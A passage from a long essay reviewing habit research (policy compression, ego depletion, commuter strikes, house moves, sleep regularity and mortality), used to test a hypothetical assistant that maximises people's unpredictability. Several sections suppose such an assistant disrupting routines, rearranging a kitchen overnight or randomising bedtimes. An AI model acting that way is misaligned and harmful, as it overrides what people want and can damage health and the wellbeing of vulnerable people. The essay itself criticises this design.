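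Wu and Sims also calculated a reaction time for every position, and it was longest in those dangerous places. But they defined reaction time as a fixed delay plus the information cost, with arbitrarily chosen constants, so the two were certain to be linked. Their simulations give a precise prediction about people but don't test it.

In another experiment, the layout of the map changed every 100 attempts. Agents with simple policies lost less reward immediately after each change, but agents with complex policies did better once they had learned the new layout. The simple policies held up better at first because they depended less on the old layout, even though people often think of habits as brittle. A cue-triggered habit may behave differently, since it depends on a particular feature of the setting.

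### Compressed policies, stored values or plain repetition

That difference is part of a wider dispute about what a habit is. The view that a habit is a compressed policy explains why people in the travel experiment ignored information that could have changed their minds. It explains the stale popcorn result less well, because someone who simplifies by doing the same thing everywhere should have eaten the popcorn in the meeting room as well as in the cinema.

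The same difficulty appears in an ordinary day. If Ines goes through eight equally common situations and each triggers a different habit, such as porridge in the kitchen, a seat belt in the car and a toothbrush in the bathroom, her actions depend entirely on the situation. Her policy complexity is then 3 bits, the maximum for eight situations. Under policy compression, this should take a lot of effort, although she may do all of it without thinking. The theory best explains why she ignores the differences between one morning and another. To explain why well-practised responses to different cues also feel easy, it would need an added assumption that practice reduces the effort per bit.

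A second account, from *model-free* reinforcement learning, treats habits as stored values. The agent remembers how well each action has turned out in each situation but does not predict its consequences. The stored value moves a little towards each new result. Suppose porridge has a stored value of 1 for Ines, toast is worth 0.6, and a new brand of oats makes porridge worth nothing. If each bad bowl reduces porridge's current stored value by a tenth, porridge still has a higher value than toast after four bad bowls, and she switches only after the fifth. Until then she keeps choosing porridge despite the bad results, as someone with a habit would.

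In *Habits without Values* (2019), Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig argue for a third account, in which repetition alone strengthens a habit. Each time Ines makes porridge in her kitchen, the link between the kitchen and porridge grows stronger, whether or not she enjoys it. Reward matters only because it influences what she repeats. On this view, a bad bowl slightly strengthens the habit, whereas it would lower a stored value.

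The classic experiments on insensitivity to changes in reward cannot show whether habits depend on stored values or on repetition alone. Wood and Rünger describe studies in which people learned through long training to choose a particular food when they saw a certain picture. After eating as much of that food as they wanted, they still chose it when they saw the picture again. Both accounts predict this, because the stored value had not had time to change and a link formed by repetition alone contains no value.

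Studies outside the laboratory have a similar problem separating reward from repetition, because people mostly repeat things they like. Lally and colleagues did not pay their volunteers for each repetition, but the volunteers had chosen actions they wanted to do, so reward and repetition increased together. A better test would compare an action people perform often for a small reward with one they perform rarely for a large reward. *Gamification of Behavior Change* treats learning from reward and strengthening through repetition as complementary, which seems the most likely explanation.

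Policy compression already includes both reward and repetition. In its formula, Q(s, a) depends on reward, while P(a) depends only on how often the person takes the action. Wu and Sims's algorithm updates P(a) by repetition alone. With an update rate of 0.1, eating porridge one more morning raises P(porridge) from 90% to 91%, regardless of how it tasted. The remaining disagreement with Miller and colleagues is largely about whether people have one such default for all situations or a separate one for each cue, and the popcorn evidence supports separate defaults.

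The dispute affects how much an assistant could infer from Ines's routine. If her habit is a stored value, she has probably enjoyed porridge in the past. If it is a compressed policy, porridge is a good enough choice given the effort of choosing. But if repetition alone produced the habit, she may have started because the previous tenant left some oats, and the habit is then weak evidence that she likes porridge.

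### Effort saved and control lost

Policy complexity and effective empowerment are both zero for someone who has porridge every morning, but the two theories judge this in opposite ways. Policy compression treats the zero as effort saved, and an empowerment assistant treats it as control that she lacks. The two quantities are closely related:

H(A) = I(S; A) + H(A | S)

H(A) is the total uncertainty about what a person will have for breakfast. It is the sum of two parts: policy complexity, which is the part that depends on the situation, and the uncertainty that remains once the situation is known. The second part is the upper limit on her effective empowerment, and she reaches it if one can always tell from the table what she made. If she follows a rigid routine and always has the same breakfast, H(A) is zero, so both parts are zero.

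The table uses the earlier example in which toast is better on one morning in ten. The first four rows show the best policy at each β, and the last shows someone who chooses between the two breakfasts by tossing a coin. Effective empowerment covers a single morning, as in the earlier kitchen examples.

| How Ines chooses | Has the better breakfast | Policy complexity | Effective empowerment, observer knows which breakfast is better | Effective empowerment, observer does not know |
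|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 90% | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| β = 3 | 95.3% | 0.19 bits | 0.13 bits | 0.32 bits |
| β = 5 | 99.3% | 0.41 bits | 0.04 bits | 0.45 bits |
| No limit on β | 100% | 0.47 bits | 0 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Like the neighbour with the umbrella, the coin-tosser scores the most empowerment. Her policy complexity of zero is misleading too, because it implies that choosing at random takes as little effort as following a habit. That may be true of someone who really tosses a coin, but a person who stands in front of the cupboard unable to decide also has low policy complexity, and she may find the choice exhausting. The measure includes the effort of fitting an action to a situation but not the effort of choosing between options that seem equally good.

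For everyone else in the table, the result depends on what the observer knows. If the observer cannot tell which breakfast is better, all the uncertainty about her choice counts towards her score, including the part that policy compression penalises. Keeping to porridge at β = 1 then saves her effort but reduces her empowerment. An assistant could make the toast mornings easier to notice, perhaps by mentioning that her train leaves early. This would effectively raise β and improve both her breakfasts and her score.

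If the observer does know which breakfast is better, the same help eventually lowers her score. Raising β from 1 to 3 gives her the better breakfast more often and raises her score. Raising it from 3 to 5 improves her breakfasts further but reduces her score from 0.13 bits to 0.04, because the observer can now predict her choice almost exactly.

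## How habits serve goals and how they defeat them

Ines probably once had a reason for eating porridge, perhaps that it was cheap or that her doctor had mentioned cholesterol. Wood and Neal (2007) explain in *A New Look at Habits and the Habit–Goal Interface* that a goal leads someone to repeat an action, but once the action is a habit, the goal no longer has to come to mind. In their example, someone starts buying a newspaper with the morning coffee to get information or to waste time. After enough mornings, the sight of the barista can prompt the purchase.

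Buying the newspaper may still serve the person's original goal, but they would tend to buy it even if the goal had changed. The same mechanism can therefore help or hinder people.

### What goals do once a habit exists

Goals bring people to the cues that trigger their habits. Getting ready for work varies too much to run entirely on habit, so people need to have work in mind while they look for their keys. Once they are driving, the familiar streets can be enough to keep them on the route. On Saturday, someone who sets out to buy groceries along the same streets may drive to the office out of habit.

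People also infer plausible goals from their habits, because they often have little direct insight into why they act. In another of Wood and Neal's examples, a student who always does homework at the computer after dinner may conclude that she cares about her grades. This can help her even if the habit began for some other reason, because she now has a standard that helps her notice when she is surfing the web instead. But such inferences make it harder for an assistant to learn why Ines eats porridge. If it asks her, she may say that she loves it, having inferred this from how often she eats it.

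It is unclear how much people rely on such inferences. Students who kept hourly diaries for Wood and colleagues thought their habits revealed less about them than their other actions did.

Most habits begin with a goal, so they should usually suit the people who have them. Wood and Neal cite a meta-analysis of 33 studies in which people with stronger habits also had more favourable intentions towards the action, with a moderate correlation of 0.43. This may be partly because people infer their intentions from their habits.

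Intentions seem to matter less once a habit is strong. For actions such as driving, recycling and buying fast food, people's intentions predicted their later behaviour mainly when their habits were weak. In *A Systematic Review Examining the Relationship Between Habit and Physical Activity Behavior*, Feil, Allion and colleagues (2021) advise caution about this pattern, citing a simulation by Rebar and colleagues which suggests that unsuitable statistical models can produce it as a by-product.

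### Exams, pastries and hot cereal

If a habit can run without a goal, it should keep running when people are too worn out to think about their goals. Neal, Wood and Drolet (2013) tested this in five studies in *How Do People Adhere to Goals When Willpower Is Low?* They relied on the then-popular theory of *ego depletion*, which holds that willpower is limited and that effort temporarily uses it up.

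In the first study, 65 students in Los Angeles reported what they ate for breakfast and which parts of the newspaper they read. The researchers compared two weeks with exams and two without. A separate group of 18 students had rated each action as good or bad for them. The table shows how often students performed an average action of each kind, out of two possible occasions.

| Action | Strength of habit | Exam weeks | Other weeks |
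|---|---|---|---|
| Good, such as eating hot cereal | Strong | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Good | Weak | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Bad, such as eating pastry | Strong | 1.05 | 0.55 |
| Bad | Weak | 0.11 | 0.14 |

Strong habits of both kinds became more frequent during exams, while weak ones hardly changed. The pattern was statistically significant for seven of the 12 actions, including eating hot cereal, the closest of these to Ines's porridge. The researchers left out two further actions, reading the comics and reading the business section, because almost nobody did either during exams. With those included, the result narrowly missed significance.

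In the second study, 72 students each named two goals, such as getting good grades and keeping fit, and listed actions that helped or hindered them. They then kept a diary for four days. On two of those days they used their weaker hand for everyday tasks such as opening doors, which was supposed to drain their willpower. On the weaker-hand days they were more likely to act on strong habits, both helpful and unhelpful, but they did not clearly become worse at pursuing their goals. The share of helpful actions they performed was 56% on both kinds of day. The share of unhelpful actions was 52% on the weaker-hand days and 48% on the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

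In one experiment, 59 business students chose snacks before or after a difficult exam. In another, 134 people online wrote about the previous day before choosing snacks, and half of them had to avoid repeating any word. In both, the demanding task made people favour their usual snacks, whether healthy or not. Neal and colleagues estimate that the exam raised the chance of choosing a strongly habitual snack by 21 percentage points if it was healthy and 28 if it was unhealthy.

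Those two estimates are unreliable. The equation behind them has no separate term for habit strength, so it gives every snack the same chance before the exam, about 8%. Everyone had to choose one snack from each set of four, so the four chances should add up to 100%, but they add up to 33%. The main statistical test did include habit strength and still found a shift towards habit, but its size is uncertain.

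### What remains without ego depletion

Several large replication projects have since failed to find ego depletion or have found only a very small effect. These results cast the most doubt on the experiments with the weaker hand and the unrepeated words, because both tasks were meant to drain willpower. The exam studies depend less on the theory, because exams also bring stress and take up time, and either could make people fall back on habits.

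The benefit for good habits was also weaker than the harm from bad ones. In the first two studies, the increase in strong good habits was at the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.047 and p = 0.051), while the increase in strong bad habits was much clearer. In 2007, Wood and Neal had already described a four-day diary study in which the same weaker-hand task made people worse at suppressing unwanted habits but had minimal effect on the actions they wanted to perform.

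Better evidence comes from research that does not rely on ego depletion. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, Mazar and Neal, 2021) describes an experiment in which people practised pressing a particular key for each of several symbols. The researchers then changed the correct keys. People learned the new keys easily, but they pressed the old ones when they had to respond very quickly and the right ones when they had a little more time.

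Stress can have a similar effect, and sticking to a habit can then help. In another experiment described in the same review, people learned which of two responses brought a reward, and the researchers then withheld the reward for some periods. Stressed people kept making their usual choice, while the others tried alternatives. When the rewards came back, the unstressed people were still exploring, so the stressed people earned more overall.

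A study of exercise comes closest to showing that a good habit helps in ordinary life. For two weeks, Rebar and colleagues recorded people's daily intentions to exercise and measured their movement with a sensor. People with stronger exercise habits were more active on days when their intentions were weak, but habit strength made no difference on days when intentions were strong. The researchers did not assign the habits, so people with stronger ones may have differed in other ways too.

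Evidence suggests that people rely more on habits when they lack time or attention, even if willpower does not get used up. Ordinary tiredness may have little effect, since McLaurin and colleagues found only a slight link between sleepiness and acting out of habit.

### Self-control by way of habit

People with good self-control may seldom need to resist impulses, because their habits already serve their goals, although psychologists have often described self-control as the effort of resisting. In *Effortless inhibition* (2014), Adriaanse and colleagues found that habit helped explain the link between self-control and unhealthy snacking. Gillebaart and Adriaanse extended this work to exercise with a survey at a local gym in *Self-control Predicts Exercise Behavior by Force of Habit* (2017).

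According to *How Does Self-Control Promote Health Behaviors?*, Galla and Duckworth (2015) found that habits linked self-control to healthy eating, exercise and sleep. They also followed people over time and found that habits explained why those with more self-control were more successful in meeting their meditation goals. They suggest that people with good self-control arrange their surroundings and remove obstacles, which lets them repeat an action until it becomes a habit.

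All these studies use *mediation analysis*. If people with more self-control exercise more, but the difference shrinks when researchers compare people with equally strong habits, then self-control may work partly through habit. The method cannot easily establish whether the habit or the exercise came first, because someone who exercises a lot for any reason will probably report that it feels automatic. Following people over time helps, but people with more self-control may also have other advantages, such as a quieter home, that could explain the difference.

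The fifth study by Neal and colleagues seems to contradict this account. In a survey of 164 students, those with less self-control devoted more of their exam preparation to their most habitual study methods. But the two findings could both be true, because people with good self-control may build better habits and still find it easier to try something else when a habit does not suit the task.

If Galla and Duckworth are right, some of the people with the most control over their lives, in the everyday sense, have low effective empowerment for much of the day. Someone who has arranged her evenings so that she exercises without debating it has deliberately made her behaviour easy to predict.

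### When the goal changes and the habit does not

Slips are the mildest way habits defeat goals. Wood, Mazar and Neal cite research in which people made six or seven slips a week, often by doing the usual thing when they meant to do something else. In another study they cite, a quarter of consumers failed to use a new product as they had intended because they fell back on an old habit.

A more serious problem arises when people change their minds but carry on as before. Wood and Neal describe a meta-analysis of 47 studies that changed people's intentions. Behaviour then changed by 0.74 standard deviations for actions people perform only occasionally, such as enrolling on a course, but by only 0.22 for actions they can repeat often in the same setting, such as wearing a seat belt. The comparison is based on whether an action could become a habit, so it does not prove that habits caused the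 difference. Enrolling once may be easier than remembering a seat belt every day.

An experiment measured how strong people's habits of drinking sugary drinks were. Tired people found a message about the health risks of sugar more persuasive than rested people did. But in a later taste test, the tired people with strong habits drank the sugary drinks anyway.

Gardner, Rebar and colleagues (2024), in *What is habit and how can it be used*, think that researchers have exaggerated this conflict between habits and intentions. Many real-world studies compare a strong habit with a weak intention to do the same thing, but someone with a weak intention to spend money may not have a strong intention to save it. When studies outside the laboratory look at people who intend to act against a habit, they often find that these people follow their intention. Laboratory tasks may also make habits look more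 powerful than they are, because someone who has to press a key at once has little chance to stop, whereas a smoker can stop before reaching for a cigarette or before lighting it.

Gardner and colleagues argue that forming a habit may be neither necessary nor sufficient for lasting change. People may not need a habit, because enjoyment or satisfaction with the results can keep them going. A habit may also not be enough, because a strong intention to stop can override it and a change of setting can remove its cue. They find no compelling evidence that habits persistently overpower intentions in the long run. However, they accept that the learned link between cue and behaviour can survive after the behaviour stops, and some people who have changed their diet still struggle in familiar places months later.

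It is unclear from long-term data how much habits help people persist. Feil and colleagues reviewed 15 longitudinal studies of habit and physical activity, lasting from one week to two years, and rated five as good, five as fair and five as poor. People with stronger habits were generally more active, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.62, but most studies relied on self-reported activity.

The direction of the effect is also unclear. One team analysed data from two samples of about 2,000 older adults each, at three points over a year. In the first sample, the clearer pattern was that habit predicted later activity, which in turn predicted later habit. In the second, activity predicted later habit, which in turn predicted later activity. Both effects were very small. Exercise may build habits, habits may sustain exercise, or both, but these studies can't separate the two well enough to measure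 how much habit contributes to exercise.

### Whether a habit can do without a goal

Some psychologists reject the idea that habits ever become independent of goals. Kruglanski and Szumowska (2020), in *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven*, argue that people with habits do respond when an action becomes less rewarding or less likely to work, but more slowly, because they pay less attention to the consequences. In the psychologists' view, a habit that long outlasts its original goal has probably become attached to a different one.

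The stale popcorn study shows how hard this is to test. The researchers measured how hungry the moviegoers were and how much they liked the popcorn, but neither explained why those with strong habits kept eating. Jan De Houwer, another critic of the standard view, suggested that these moviegoers might value popcorn as part of going to the cinema. Wood, Mazar and Neal object that someone can always propose one more goal, so no experiment could refute the claim that every habit serves a goal. That is a good objection to the general claim, but researchers can still test particular goals. For example, they could ask people how much popcorn matters to a trip to the cinema and check whether their answers predict how much they eat.

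Wood, Mazar and Neal also have direct evidence that settings can bring habitual actions to mind. In one experiment, researchers showed runners the name of a place where they usually ran, too briefly for them to notice it. Frequent runners then recognised the words "running" and "jogging" faster. Their own stated goals for running, such as health, had no such effect, although goals did bring running to mind for occasional runners. But the experiment measured only thoughts of running, and going for a run may still require a goal.

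Studies of brain damage also make it likely that the brain has at least partly separate systems for habits and goals. Parkinson's disease can impair habit learning while leaving people able to learn the same tasks by using explicit knowledge, and people with amnesia can show the reverse. These studies do not show that any particular everyday habit uses only one of the systems.

The two sides also interpret the same data differently. De Houwer's team trained people to earn points by pressing one of two keys for pictures of fruit, then told them that the other key would now earn the points. People switched, as one would expect if they were pursuing points. Wood, Mazar and Neal reanalysed the response times and found that people were slower on the pictures meant to encourage habits. On their fitted lines, the gap was about 0.2 seconds at first and had almost disappeared after 36 trials. They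 think people needed the extra time to suppress the old response.

De Houwer, Buabang and colleagues (2023) replied in *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits* that this reanalysis is misleading and that a finer-grained one supports the goal-directed account. Another weakness of the reanalysis they criticise is that it covers only the trials after the change, so it cannot rule out that people had always been slower on those pictures.

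The evidence favours Wood, Mazar and Neal's narrower claim that a cue can prompt an action without the goal that first motivated it, but it does not establish that no goal is involved. The practical disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because both sides accept that habits adjust slowly and that people can override them.

### Two ways to read a low score

Suppose Ines's sister picks up her phone every night in bed. If Kruglanski and Szumowska are right, she gets something from it, perhaps company or distraction. Her predictability is then poor evidence that she has lost control, and an assistant that disrupted the habit would take that benefit away. If Wood, Mazar and Neal are right, the pillow may be prompting her to do something that no longer gives her anything she wants. In that case, her low effective empowerment is a correct sign that she is stuck.

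But even if every habit serves some goal, that goal may not matter much to the person with the habit. The sister may want distraction but want eight hours' sleep much more. Both theories therefore allow for habits people would rather not have and habits they are glad to have.

Predictability is a poor way to find unwanted habits. Wood and Neal cite diary studies in which people noted each time they wanted to change something they were doing, thinking or feeling. Only about a quarter of these unwanted responses were strong habits. An assistant that looked only for strong habits would miss most of what people wanted to change. It would also pick out many actions they did not want to change. In the survey by Rebar and colleagues, people had intended about seven in ten of the actions they started out of habit.

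### What the assistant would have to know

More data on behaviour would not solve the problem, because the same behaviour can relate to what people want in different ways. Suppose Ines, her sister and her flatmate each take a phone to bed on nine evenings in ten and a book on the tenth. Ines always takes the one she wants. Her sister wants the book on nine evenings in ten, but her choice doesn't depend on what she wants that evening. The flatmate also wants the book on nine evenings in ten, but always takes the unwanted one.

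| Person | Takes what she wants | Effective empowerment, observer does not know what she wants | Effective empowerment, observer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 100% | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |
| Sister | 18% | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Flatmate | 0% | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |

All three women take the same things to bed equally often, with the same results, so any measure that uses only the probabilities of their actions and outcomes must give them the same score. Their capacity empowerment is also the same, at 1 bit. If the observer learns what they want, only the sister still scores above zero, as did the woman who picked her breakfast at random.

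Goal revelation, the information that someone's behaviour gives about her goal, is the difference between the last two columns. It differs between Ines and her sister, but it is 0.47 bits for both Ines and the flatmate. Someone who always acts against her goal reveals it as clearly as someone who always acts on it.

The assistant would need to know whether each woman wants the habit to continue, and how it asks matters. *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* studied helping behaviour in 809 adults and coffee drinking in 112 students. Habit predicted what people did at least as well as inner states such as mood, yet people mostly explained their behaviour by their inner states. If the assistant asks the sister why she uses her phone in bed, she may say she is too tired to read, even if habit is the main reason. It would learn more by asking whether she would like to stop, and asking again a few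 weeks later in case her first answer only reflected a bad night.

A test like the stale popcorn one could show whether the sister has a habit, but not whether she wants it. Someone with a strong seat-belt habit might buckle up even in a parked car and still be glad to have it.

Signs that someone is struggling against a habit are more useful. Gardner and colleagues expect someone who resists a habit of checking the phone to feel a growing conscious urge to check it. If the sister buys an alarm clock so that she can leave her phone in the kitchen, she gives the assistant good evidence of what she wants. But with no phone beside the bed, she can only pick up the book, so her capacity empowerment at bedtime falls from 1 bit to zero.

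Succeeding would not raise her effective empowerment either. If she keeps the phone within reach and gradually cuts down, her score rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit when she is taking the phone to bed every other night. It then falls back to 0.47 bits when she takes it one night in ten, and to zero once she reads every night as she intended. An assistant that maximised this score would help her cut down to every other night and no further.

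## What people lose and gain when a routine is broken

On 5 and 6 February 2014, a strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for some or all of the time. Thousands of people who took the same route every morning had to find another. Researchers have recorded what people did after strikes, house moves and changes of university broke their routines. These events are the closest available test of what would happen to Ines if an assistant rearranged her kitchen overnight.

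### Two days without the usual train

In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) tracked commuters through the strike using records from Oyster cards, which passengers touch on a reader at each end of a journey. They selected 18,113 people who had travelled between 7 and 10 am on every ordinary working day over four weeks and on at least one day of the strike. They defined each person's usual journey as the pair of stations that person had used most often before the strike.

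Nearly four in five of these commuters deviated from their usual journey during the strike. After the stations reopened, their chance of making the usual journey fell 5.7 percentage points more than that of people who had not deviated. Among commuters who had never varied their journey before the strike, the share who had switched by 14 February was 5.4 points higher for those who had deviated during it. Nothing stopped these people from going back to their old route, so Larcom and colleagues infer that about one in twenty had been missing a better one.

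That figure is probably too high. Someone who started a new job that week would have changed their journey during the strike and kept the new one afterwards, for reasons unrelated to the strike. When the researchers compared people by whether one of their usual stations had closed, the difference among commuters who had never varied their journey was 2.6 points. That figure is probably too low, because Oyster records do not show where people change trains, so someone whose connecting station closed would count as unaffected.

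The strike added about 4.5 minutes to each journey for the people who deviated, or 18 minutes over two days. Afterwards their journeys were about 20 seconds shorter each way, compared with those of other commuters. At 40 seconds a day, they would recover the lost time in 27 working days. But more than half of the 20 seconds comes from other commuters' journeys becoming slightly longer, so a more cautious estimate is two or three months. Larcom and colleagues conclude that the strike saved more time than was lost, assuming the gains last four years, but their data cover only six working days after the strike.

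Larcom and colleagues also ask why people had not found the better routes earlier. They calculate that a commuter who knew the likely benefit would have refused to try another route only if a single attempt cost more than £380. The sum is large partly because they value commuting time highly. Saving forty seconds a day adds up to about eleven and a half hours over four years, so £380 values each hour at over £30. Even at a third of that value, it is hard to believe that one morning's experiment would cost so much. The version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* concludes, slightly more cautiously, that search costs *alone* are unlikely to explain the behaviour.

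Missing information seems to be a large part of the explanation. The Underground map distorts distances, so a passenger cannot tell from it that Covent Garden and Leicester Square are only 260 metres apart. In most of the researchers' comparisons, the strike changed behaviour more in areas where the map was more distorted. There was weaker evidence that it also had a larger effect on people who had been using slower lines.

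If commuters lacked information, an assistant could give them the same benefit without closing a station, by telling them once that another route is quicker. The argument for forced disruption is that telling people may not be enough. Online journey planners already existed in 2014, and many commuters had still not found their best route.

### Moving house and changing university

Advice may work better when a routine is already broken. Verplanken and Roy (2016), in *Empowering interventions to promote sustainable lifestyles*, tested this with 800 people. Half had recently moved house, and the other half lived in matched households that had not moved. Only some people in each half received help with living more sustainably. Everyone reported at the start and eight weeks later how often they did 25 things that affect the environment.

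The help changed behaviour more among the recent movers, even after the researchers accounted for past behaviour, habit strength and intentions. The results also suggest that people remain more open to change for about three months after a move. A simple daily habit takes roughly two months to form, so this timing is consistent with new habits replacing the old ones.

The researchers could decide who received help but not who moved house, and people who have just moved may differ from their neighbours in ways that matching does not remove. The study also relied entirely on self-reported behaviour, and people who have just received advice on saving energy may overstate how much they save.

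*Habit Discontinuity, Self-Activation, and the Diminishing Influence* (Thomas, Poortinga and Sautkina, 2016) reports a similar pattern without any intervention, using national survey data on 18,053 people in the UK. People with stronger environmental views commuted by car less, but only if they had moved recently, and the difference faded as the time since the move increased. Moving house may break the driving habit and give people a chance to act on their values. Alternatively, people who care about the environment may choose homes near a railway station and gradually return to driving.

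In the survey, the movers' own values guided how their habits changed, and in the experiment the advice did. The University of Bath's *Capitalise on life transitions to instil change* recommends that policy-makers use such moments, and identifies first-time buyers as a promising group. An assistant that maximises effective empowerment would also disrupt Ines's habits, but it would have no preference about what replaced them, provided that the result was hard to predict, so anyone else with something to sell could influence her new habits instead.

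Wood and colleagues studied what happens when a routine is broken and nobody guides the change. They asked 115 students about their exercise, newspaper reading and television watching a month before and a month after they transferred to Texas A&M University. They measured the strength of each habit by how often and how consistently the student had done it at the old university.

After a move, students with strong exercise habits kept them if they exercised in the same sort of place as before, such as at home or in a gym. If the place changed, they exercised less. The place made little difference to students whose exercise habits had been weak. Most students intended to exercise after the move, rating their intention 7.7 out of 9 on average, so some of them probably lost a habit they wanted.

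Wood and colleagues also asked students how much the circumstances of their exercise had changed overall, and this measure of disruption gives a more hopeful result. Among students with strong habits, intentions made hardly any difference to how much they exercised when little had changed, but when a lot had changed, those who most wanted to exercise exercised much more than the rest. Losing the cue let people act on what they wanted, and those who stopped were mostly those who had little desire to exercise.

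The two results support different conclusions, and the study is too small to show which is more typical. Wood and colleagues tested four kinds of change for each of three activities, and strong habits were disrupted in seven of the twelve combinations, one of them only marginally. Students also chose where to exercise, so those who wanted to drop a habit may have deliberately changed its setting. The researchers mostly found no sign of this, but they accept that only an experiment could establish the cause.

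A small change in company was enough to break students' habit of reading a newspaper, whether they went from reading alone to reading with others or the reverse. An assistant might therefore disrupt Ines's breakfast routine just by talking to her while she stirs her oats, because she would no longer be alone with the radio.

People who set out to change often find it useful to move somewhere new. Wood and colleagues cite earlier research in which 36% of people's accounts of successful attempts to change their lives involved moving, compared with 13% of their accounts of unsuccessful attempts. These are recollections, and people whose lives have improved may give the move too much credit. They still suggest that the same disruption could be a nuisance to Ines and a relief to her sister, who wants to stop taking her phone to bed.

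### Variety, mood and meaning

The most direct support for unpredictability comes from *Association between real-world experiential diversity and positive affect*, in which Heller, Shi and colleagues tracked people's locations and repeatedly asked them how they felt. People were in a better mood on days when their location varied more. The researchers measured unpredictability as *roaming entropy*, which is high when someone spreads the day across many places and low when they spend it all in one.

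Roaming entropy and effective empowerment measure different things, so this result may not support an assistant that tries to make people less predictable. Suppose a postwoman divides each day equally between the depot, two villages and her home, always in the same order. An observer who looks at one day's locations finds four equally common places, which gives 2 bits of roaming entropy. Someone who knows her round can predict where she will be at any hour, so her effective empowerment is zero. Her days are varied even though her routine is fixed, and this study gives no reason to think that making her round unpredictable would make her happier.

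The direction of cause is also uncertain. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Members in the Media*, Catherine Hartley, one of the researchers, explains that people who had a more varied day tended to feel better the next day, and people who felt better tended to have a more varied day afterwards. The order of events makes it more plausible that variety improves mood but does not prove it, since someone recovering from flu, for example, will go out more and feel better as the week goes on.

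Two studies of young adults cited in *Routineness of Social Interactions Is Associated With Higher Affective Well-Being* link routine to a greater sense of meaning. In the first, by Heintzelman and King (2019), people who preferred routines found more meaning in their lives, and also reported more meaning while doing something routine. The later study tested whether this was just because people make routines of things that already matter to them, such as seeing family or working towards a goal. The link remained after accounting for the routine's purpose, and even dull routines went with a slightly greater sense of meaning.

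The link between routine and meaning is small. On seven-point scales, when someone rated an activity one point more routine, they reported about a tenth of a point more meaning. The young adults were also reporting on their existing routines, and nobody assigned them to keep or give one up, so a good week could have made them both more regular and more content.

Results for older people are mixed. *Routineness of Social Interactions* links routine contact with other people to better mood in older adults, but it also cites studies in which a stronger preference for routine went with more anxiety and depression, and repetitive activities with less happiness. These correlations could arise because anxious people turn to routine for comfort, in which case taking it away would make things worse, or because a dull life makes people unhappy, in which case more variety would help.

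In *Life History, Identity, and Recovery in People with Mental Health Conditions*, people's accounts of their routines were as mixed as the statistics. Some found routine a refuge that kept them calm and stable, while others found it monotonous and felt that their lives had no purpose. One interviewee's favourite activity was hanging out the washing, which is probably the first job an assistant would take over if it handled predictable chores.

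### Regular sleep and survival

Sleep is among the most habitual things people do, and losing regularity might do the most harm there. Windred, Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Sleep regularity is a stronger predictor of mortality risk than sleep duration*, studied about 61,000 people, mostly in their fifties, sixties and seventies, who had worn a motion sensor on the wrist for a week. The researchers measured how often each person was in the same state, asleep or awake, at any two moments 24 hours apart. The resulting score is 100 for someone who sleeps at identical times every day and 0 for someone who sleeps at random times.

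Over the next six years or so, 565 people in the least regular fifth of sleepers died, compared with 288 in the most regular fifth. After the researchers allowed for age, sex and ethnicity, the death rate was 48% lower in the most regular group. When they also allowed for smoking, income, exercise, shift work and several other factors, it was 30% lower. Regularity predicted death better than hours of sleep did.

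| Regularity of sleep | Death rate relative to the least regular fifth, all adjustments |
|---|---|
| Least regular fifth | 1 |
| Second fifth | 0.80 |
| Middle fifth | 0.75 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.72 |
| Most regular fifth | 0.70 |

Most of the difference is between the least regular fifth and everyone else. A person who is already fairly regular would apparently gain little from a rigid routine, and an occasional late night is little cause for alarm.

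An assistant that rewards unpredictability would encourage more than an occasional late night. Suppose Ines goes to bed at eleven every night, and the assistant gets her to choose at random between ten, eleven, midnight and one. Her effective empowerment at bedtime rises from zero to 2 bits, as it did with the four breakfasts. If she always sleeps for the same number of hours, her bedtime and waking time will each shift by an average of an hour and a quarter from one day to the next. That would take about 21 points off her sleep score. Someone with the typical score of 81 would fall to about 60, close to the average for the least regular fifth.

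If irregular sleep caused all of the difference in deaths, that change would raise her death rate by about a third. It probably does not cause all of it. Illness can disturb sleep and also kill people, and the adjustments for illness were weak. The participants described their health between 2006 and 2010 but wore the sensors between 2013 and 2016. Someone who developed heart disease between the two would be recorded as a healthy person who slept irregularly and then died. The fall from 48% to 30% also shows how much of the original difference came from other factors. The least regular sleepers were more than twice as likely to smoke as the most regular.

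*Sleep Regularity and Mortality* (Cribb, Sha and colleagues, 2023) is a second large analysis, covering 88,975 people and 3,010 deaths. It drew on the same research project, the UK Biobank, so it checks the calculations but is not independent confirmation. In a commentary on it, *Another benefit of regular sleep*, Huang (2023) notes that direct evidence on disrupted sleep patterns is still sparse and comes mostly from shift workers. The evidence may not get much better, because an ethics committee is unlikely to approve a trial in which thousands of people sleep at random times for years. It is still strong enough to make randomising anyone's bedtime a bad idea, since the person would gain only a higher score.

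### People who need things to stay the same

An average would not show how badly a broken routine could affect some people. The possible signs of autism in the standard diagnostic criteria include distress at small changes and a need to take the same route or eat the same food every day. Someone with these signs might find a rearranged kitchen unbearable, where Ines would find it annoying. Their effective empowerment is also likely to be low for much of the day, so an assistant that looked for the largest possible increase would give them particular attention.

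For someone with dementia, a habit may be the only way left to do something. Wood, Mazar and Neal note that people with amnesia can still learn habits. If the same is true of a man with dementia who makes tea by reaching for the kettle where it has always stood, moving it could stop him making tea for good. Ines can look for the oats and build a new habit in a couple of months, but he may be unable to do either. His capacity empowerment would then fall as well, so an assistant maximising capacity would have reason to avoid this disruption.

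Keeping regular hours is part of one treatment for bipolar disorder, in which people have episodes of mania and depression. In interpersonal and social rhythm therapy, a therapist helps the person get up, eat, see people and go to bed at steady times, because disturbed sleep and daily rhythms may help to bring on an episode. The therapy also includes work on relationships, so a trial of the whole therapy cannot show how much the regular hours contribute. But an assistant that made those hours less predictable would be working against the therapist.

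An assistant could ask about such conditions and make exceptions for them, but many people have no diagnosis, and others would rather not discuss theirs with an assistant. A safer rule would be to treat every routine as one that someone might need, and to ask before disturbing it.

### One strike or a strike every month

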